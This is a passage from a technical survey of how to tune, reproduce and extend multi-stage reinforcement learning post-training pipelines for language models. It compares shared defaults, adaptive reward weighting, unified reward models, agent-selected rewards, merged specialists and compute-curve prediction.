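With the paper's full recipe, which starts with a round of fine-tuning and uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, refusals stayed near 0.2% over 150 steps. The released settings file set the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, and at that rate the policy collapsed into refusals even after fine-tuning. The refusal rate was 0.9% in the first fifth of training, 15.7% in the second and 85.2% in the third, so someone who checked only the early steps would have missed the collapse. The policy also collapsed into refusals at the paper's learning rate when the fine-tuning was left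 out.

A matching score is not enough to show that a rebuild has succeeded, as KnowRL's released checkpoint illustrates. KnowRL reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. Amatya and colleagues measured a rise from 2.0% to 5.7% using the released checkpoint, so the result held up on that measure. However, the measure excludes refusals, which had risen from 10% to 93%. The starting model answered 9 of 500 questions correctly, while the trained model attempted only 35 and got 2 right.

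They also trained all five methods on the same base model and compared them using the same evaluation. None was significantly better than the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one apparent gain that came from extremely short answers. They used smaller budgets than the original ones and trained only small adapters, so the methods might do better at full scale.

Someone rebuilding a pipeline can catch some mismatches by comparing settings before looking at any scores. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of problems that models seem unable to learn, traced the values that its training and evaluation programs actually used. Of 47 constants, 30 matched the work it built on and 17 did not. The most important difference was its answer limit of 1,024 tokens. The study repeated its main evaluation with a limit of 5,120 tokens but left the training runs unchanged, and it says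 none of the results that depend on training should count as an exact numerical reproduction.

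## Adding a task or changing the base model in a hand-tuned pipeline

A complete record of a pipeline is of limited help when a team adds a task or moves to a newer base model, because many of the recorded values suited one particular policy. Rufus-Air's length limits depended on how long its policy reasoned, and its search questions depended on what that policy could already solve. The final values do not show how to find new ones, so the team has to repeat at least part of the tuning.

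### The size of the search

Suppose a team considers three rewards, three learning rates and three length limits for each stage, or 27 combinations. For seven reinforcement learning stages, as in Rufus-Air, the team would need 189 runs if the best choice in each stage did not depend on the others. If the stages interact, the team has to compare whole pipelines, and there are 27⁷ of them, or about ten billion.

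Even 189 runs is too many for most teams. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run in its main comparison of design choices for mathematics training. At that rate, 189 runs would take about three million GPU-hours, while the paper's whole study, one of the largest of its kind, took a little over 400,000.

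Starting from a default and changing one setting at a time takes far fewer runs, seven per stage or 49 in all, but it misses settings that work well only in combination, such as a high learning rate that is stable only with a reliable reward. It also treats the stages as independent, which is sometimes reasonable. Wang and colleagues got very similar mathematics results whether or not they trained on instruction following first. But in Rufus-Air, instruction-following training produced larger gains after the reasoning stage than before it.

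### What to test again after a change

Some tests are wasted if the team runs them too early. For example, a learning rate tuned against a faulty reward will need tuning again, so checking the reward comes first. The table gives a suggested order for three common changes.

| Order | New task | Replacement reward model | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward source, tested on stored answers | Chat template and scores on known examples | Chat template and answer format |
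| 2 | Prompt filter, using the checkpoint where the stage starts | Spread of scores on the policy's own answers | Supervised fine-tuning |
| 3 | Length limit and treatment of unfinished answers | Penalties and thresholds expressed in score units | Reward models and judges, tested on the new policy's answers |
| 4 | Batch size and learning rate | KL penalty and other stabilising settings | Prompt filters and length limits for each stage |
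| 5 | Scores on every existing task | Learning rate, if the pilot is unstable | Learning rates, then the stage order |

The work needed to add a task depends mostly on where its stage goes in the pipeline. A team would have to rerun five later stages if it inserted the new stage after Rufus-Air's coding stage, but only RLHF if it inserted the new stage just before RLHF.

Replacing a reward model affects the stage that uses it and any later stages. The team should recheck every penalty that adds or subtracts a fixed amount, since the new scores may have a different scale and zero point. A stronger reward model may also make some stabilising settings unnecessary.

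A new base model affects every stage, but the team can keep the verifiers' code and any solvability tests that used a separate teacher model. The team should check the chat template first. In Li, Pan and colleagues' *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a study of training on mathematics, code and puzzles, scores fell sharply when the evaluation template differed from the training template. A team that missed such a mismatch could spend weeks tuning other settings instead.

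### Which settings carry over to another model

Wang and colleagues designed their mathematics recipe to work on different models. During development they applied it to five 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, and each reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. They credit the first phase, whose 24,000-token limit brings models that reason at different lengths to a similar average of about 16,000 tokens, so the later phases need little tuning for each model. The models still differed somewhat, with between 5% and 10% of answers unfinished when the second phase began.

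This is encouraging but not a demanding test. Wang and colleagues do not identify the five checkpoints, which may all have come from the same base model. The two 8-billion-parameter models they released already scored about 86% before mathematics training, so reaching 90% took a gain of four or five points.

Wang and colleagues changed the length schedule for the 14-billion-parameter model. The model was already accurate, and they expected a 24,000-token limit to lower its score, so they started at 28,000 and went straight to 40,000. For RLHF, they used the same length limit, batch size and learning rate for both model sizes. A team changing only the size of its model could reasonably keep those RLHF values and retest the length schedule first.

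A recipe can also carry over easily but limit what the new model can achieve. Lambert says in the Interconnects interview that the Allen Institute built OLMo 3 by adding reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's. He thinks this was simpler but that R1's approach leaves more room for improvement. He is less sure it would have helped models as small as OLMo 3.

### How training on one task affects others

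Adding a task can change scores on tasks the pipeline already covers. Li and colleagues measured this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its assistant version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model with GRPO on one domain at a time, then tested it on all three domains. Their two mathematics datasets were DeepScaleR, which contains ordinary problems, and CountDown, in which the model must reach a target number using each given number exactly once.

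| Starting model | Training data | MATH500 | Coding average | Knights-and-Knaves puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 56.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |
| Base | DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 60.6 | 26.7 |
| Base | CountDown | 67.2 | 29.6 | 21.4 |
| Base | Both mathematics sets | 72.0 | 64.2 | 26.4 |
| Base | Code | 50.8 | 73.9 | 13.9 |
| Instruct | None | 69.0 | 72.9 | 10.1 |
| Instruct | DeepScaleR | 72.6 | 65.8 | 25.0 |
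| Instruct | Code | 72.0 | 76.3 | 17.6 |

Mathematics training raised puzzle scores and lowered coding scores in both models. CountDown training cut the base model's coding average by more than half, but adding DeepScaleR problems to the mix prevented most of that drop. Code training raised the instruct model's mathematics and puzzle scores but lowered the base model's.

Some of these losses may reflect formatting more than ability. Li and colleagues found that code training made the base model format its answers to other tasks inconsistently, so the evaluation program could not always extract them. Averages can also hide opposite changes, and checking only one benchmark can mislead. After mathematics training with DeepScaleR, the base model's score rose from 70 to 82 on one coding benchmark, HumanEval, but fell from 65 to 39 on the other, MBPP.

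The effect also depends on the starting model. Nemotron-Cascade's mathematics stage slightly improved coding in both 8-billion-parameter models, which had already been extensively fine-tuned. A team therefore can't predict interference in its own pipeline from another pipeline's results, and has to retest the existing tasks, preferably with more than one benchmark each.

### Shared defaults

A team can shrink the search by not tuning settings that rarely matter. Chang and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ in five of Rufus-Air's seven reinforcement learning stages, and Li and colleagues used the same value for mathematics, code and puzzles. Huang and colleagues' early reproduction of RLHF used a single learning rate for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. Fixing the learning rate cuts the options per stage from 27 to nine and the total runs from 189 to 63.

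Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest that other settings can be left alone too. They combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one choice at a time to its baseline value. Most of these variants reached a similar final pass rate but needed more computation. In a separate test, changing the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch fixed made almost no difference.

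They also found that three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well, including one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The choice of normalisation mattered much more in Rufus-Air's search stage, probably because its judge was noisier than a mathematics verifier. A default tested with one kind of reward may therefore work poorly with another.

Defaults can also fail when the model changes. Khatri and colleagues tested 32-bit precision in the model's final layer, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. In their baseline recipe, the change raised the predicted final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. It made little difference to ScaleRL on an 8-billion-parameter model, but helped again on a larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that dropped it after the small-model test would have lost that benefit when it moved to the larger model.

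### Adaptive rules

A rule that depends on the policy's behavior can carry over more easily than a fixed number. For example, ScaleRL permanently drops a prompt once the policy solves it at least 90% of the time. The same rule works for any policy, although the dropped prompts will differ.

Other rules adjust the reward itself. Qian and colleagues trained their judge with four rewards, for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The judge learned the format within about 50 steps, after which that reward had little left to teach. They therefore adjust each reward's weight according to how far its average is from a target:

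$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,\big(1+\alpha\,(\rho_k-\bar R_k)\big),\qquad w_k^{\text{new}}=\beta\,w_k+(1-\beta)\,\tilde w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the current weight of reward $k$, $\bar R_k$ is its recent average, $\rho_k$ is its target, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ slows the change. Suppose the weight is 1, the average is 0.6, the target is 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0.9. The gap of 0.3 gives $\tilde w_k$ = 1.3, and the new weight is 1.03.

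Adaptive weights did better than fixed ones in Qian and colleagues' tests, but they require more settings. Each reward needs a starting weight, a target, and a lower and upper limit. The rule for updating the weights also needs two step sizes (a larger one for rewards below their target), a value for β and an update interval. With four rewards, that can mean 20 settings instead of four fixed weights. The rule saves effort if the same settings work on a new task, but Qian and colleagues tested it only for training judges.

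### One trained reward model for every task

A more radical option is to use the same kind of reward for every task. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes RLLM, a method in which the reward model is a language model that reasons about each answer before scoring it. The team first samples answers from the policy it plans to train and has a teacher model score them. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the reward model to predict those scores, and finally trains the policy on the reward model's own scores.

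The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The policy did better on mathematics than policies trained with a rule-based verifier or a conventional reward model, and it matched or beat conventional RLHF on open-ended instructions. Many of the problems chosen for training had answers that a rule-based program can't easily check, which may explain the verifier's weaker results.

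However, the reward model does not transfer well to a new policy. Meta trained two more 32-billion-parameter reward models with the same recipe, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each became more accurate on answers like those in its training data, but neither gain carried over to the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. A team that changes its base model would have to collect new answers and retrain the reward model.

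Reward model size also mattered. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model was no better than prompting it. The successful reward model was about 19 times as large as the policy, and few teams would have the resources to use that ratio with a policy the size of Rufus-Air. Smaller ratios may work, but these experiments do not test RLLM on a large policy.

### Rewards that an agent selects or builds

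An agent can also choose a different reward for each prompt. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 checks whether any reward in a library suits the prompt. If none does, the agent either downloads a reward model from Hugging Face or writes a checker in Python. Another module tests the new reward before adding it to the library.

Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. The table gives the average score over all their benchmarks. The last Qwen figure follows from the 61.9% improvement they report.

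| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for every task | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Hand-designed reward for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.1 |

RLAR did best with both models, and it used about 80% fewer API tokens and 75% fewer GPU-hours than using GPT-5 as the judge. In the second row, where one conventional reward model, Skywork, scored everything, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.5 to 16.2. Rufus-Air uses the same Skywork model only for RLHF.

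The comparison with hand-designed rewards is less convincing. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 42.4 when trained with a hand-designed reward that checked whether the final number was right. A correct checker is unlikely to have caused that fall, but the training settings or the mixture of tasks may have been unsuitable. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RLAR beats a carefully tuned pipeline. GPT-5 also supplied reference answers and graded the conversations and translations in the evaluation, which could favour a system built around GPT-5.

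RLAR reduces the work of choosing rewards, but the team still has to set the learning rate, length limit and batch size. RLAR also makes the pipeline harder to reproduce, because a later version of GPT-5 might choose or write different rewards. The team would need to record the complete library and which reward scored each prompt.

### Separate specialists

Many difficulties in a long pipeline arise because each stage changes the weights that later stages start from. Some developers now train a separate specialist for each kind of task and merge the specialists at the end. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses in its distillation stage, with the specialists as teachers. The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the probability from the model being trained. If the model gave a token a probability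 of 0.4 and the specialist gives it 0.2, the signal is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, and training makes the token less likely.

According to Interconnects, Xiaomi introduced the method in January 2026 with MiMo Flash V2, which used about six specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. The report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 does not mention the method, and Microsoft instead combined the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on their written answers.

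With specialists, a count of 189 runs is more realistic than ten billion, because changing the coding specialist does not affect the mathematics one. Separate groups can also train one specialist each, in parallel. To add a task, a team trains one more specialist and repeats the merge. A new base model still requires a new set of specialists, and the merge has its own settings, such as the share of prompts for each task. Chang and colleagues did not try this approach for Rufus-Air.

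NVIDIA still trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 in stages, but it combined tasks whose answers had similar formats and took about as long to check, which left fewer stages to tune. The model beat Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base model, on nearly every benchmark, including LiveCodeBench (87.2 compared with 68.3). The two pipelines also differed in their fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning stages, so distillation may account for only part of the gap.

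### Predicting long runs from short ones

A team that has to search can make each test cheaper by stopping it early and predicting the rest. Khatri and colleagues fit this curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out training problems:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the pass rate where the curve flattens out. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

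The curve helps because the best configuration in a short run may not be the best in a long one. Suppose two configurations both start at 0.30 and have a $B$ of 1. The first flattens out at 0.50 and gets halfway there after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second flattens out at 0.60 but needs 6,000 GPU-hours to get halfway there.

| GPU-hours | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
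| 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A team that compared scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong configuration. Khatri and colleagues found in their experiments that larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher final scores.

For stable recipes, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted results up to 16,000, and in their longest run a curve fitted to the first 50,000 accurately predicted results up to 100,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave values of $A$ within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences between configurations may be noise.

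*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs end long before the curve flattens. It also tests a simpler formula, in which the score rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. Both formulas fitted the existing data closely and gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to twice the computation used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning varied more. The simpler formula has no upper limit, so it can't predict which configuration will level off at a higher score.

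Since predictions are most reliable up to a doubling, a team could search in rounds. It could run all 27 configurations for 4,000 GPU-hours, continue the most promising nine to 8,000, and continue the best three of those to 16,000. This would take 168,000 GPU-hours instead of 432,000, although a configuration that improves late could drop out in the first round.

Each fitted curve applies to one model and one set of training data, so a new base model needs new pilot runs. Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics, with one run that combined mathematics and code. In an RLHF stage, the reward could rise just as the fitted curve predicted while the answers got worse.

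### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Work it saves | Work that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defaults | Tuning settings that rarely matter | Checking them with new rewards and models | Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, mostly on mathematics |
| Adaptive rules | Adjusting values by hand during a run | Choosing thresholds and step sizes | Five 8-billion-parameter checkpoints in Nemotron-Cascade, and one judge |
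| One trained reward model | Designing a reward for each task | Retraining it for each policy | Mainly one 1.7-billion-parameter policy |
| Agent-selected rewards | Finding or writing rewards | All other training settings | Two 8-billion-parameter models |
| Merged specialists | Managing interactions between stages | Training each specialist, then merging | Several large models, without a direct comparison |
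| Predictions from short runs | Running every option to the end | Pilot runs for each new model | Runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours |

Shared defaults and short-run predictions are the easiest to adopt because they work with any existing pipeline. Merging specialists changes the pipeline's whole structure, so it makes more sense for a team that expects to add many tasks.

### The case for tuning each task separately

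Wang and colleagues train on one domain at a time and regard being able to choose settings for each as an advantage. A run that mixes mathematics and code may have to wait for the slower code checks. The best length limit also varies, from 12,000 tokens in their RLHF stage to as many as 48,000 in coding.

There is some direct evidence that such choices improve results, including for the advantage formula in Rufus-Air's search stage. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues compared their full pipeline with one that used the same settings throughout. Their results show that careful tuning can produce a strong model, but they don't show how much worse the model would have been with less tuning.

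Separate rewards are also easier to inspect. If a policy starts earning reward for bad summaries, a team with a written rubric can find and correct the faulty condition. Meta describes RLLM's reward model as incorporating such rubrics into its own reasoning, without explicit scoring rules. The team would have to retrain that model to correct it, which could also change the rewards for mathematics and conversation. The team still has to choose the model's training data, its teacher, and whether it scores answers singly or in pairs, but it is harder to trace how each choice affects a particular task.

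A team can limit this problem by using a trained reward model only for tasks that a verifier can't check adequately. It should also keep a fixed set of scored answers for each task and rescore all of them after every update to the reward model. If a correction for summaries also changes the scores for conversation, the team will see it before training the policy again.
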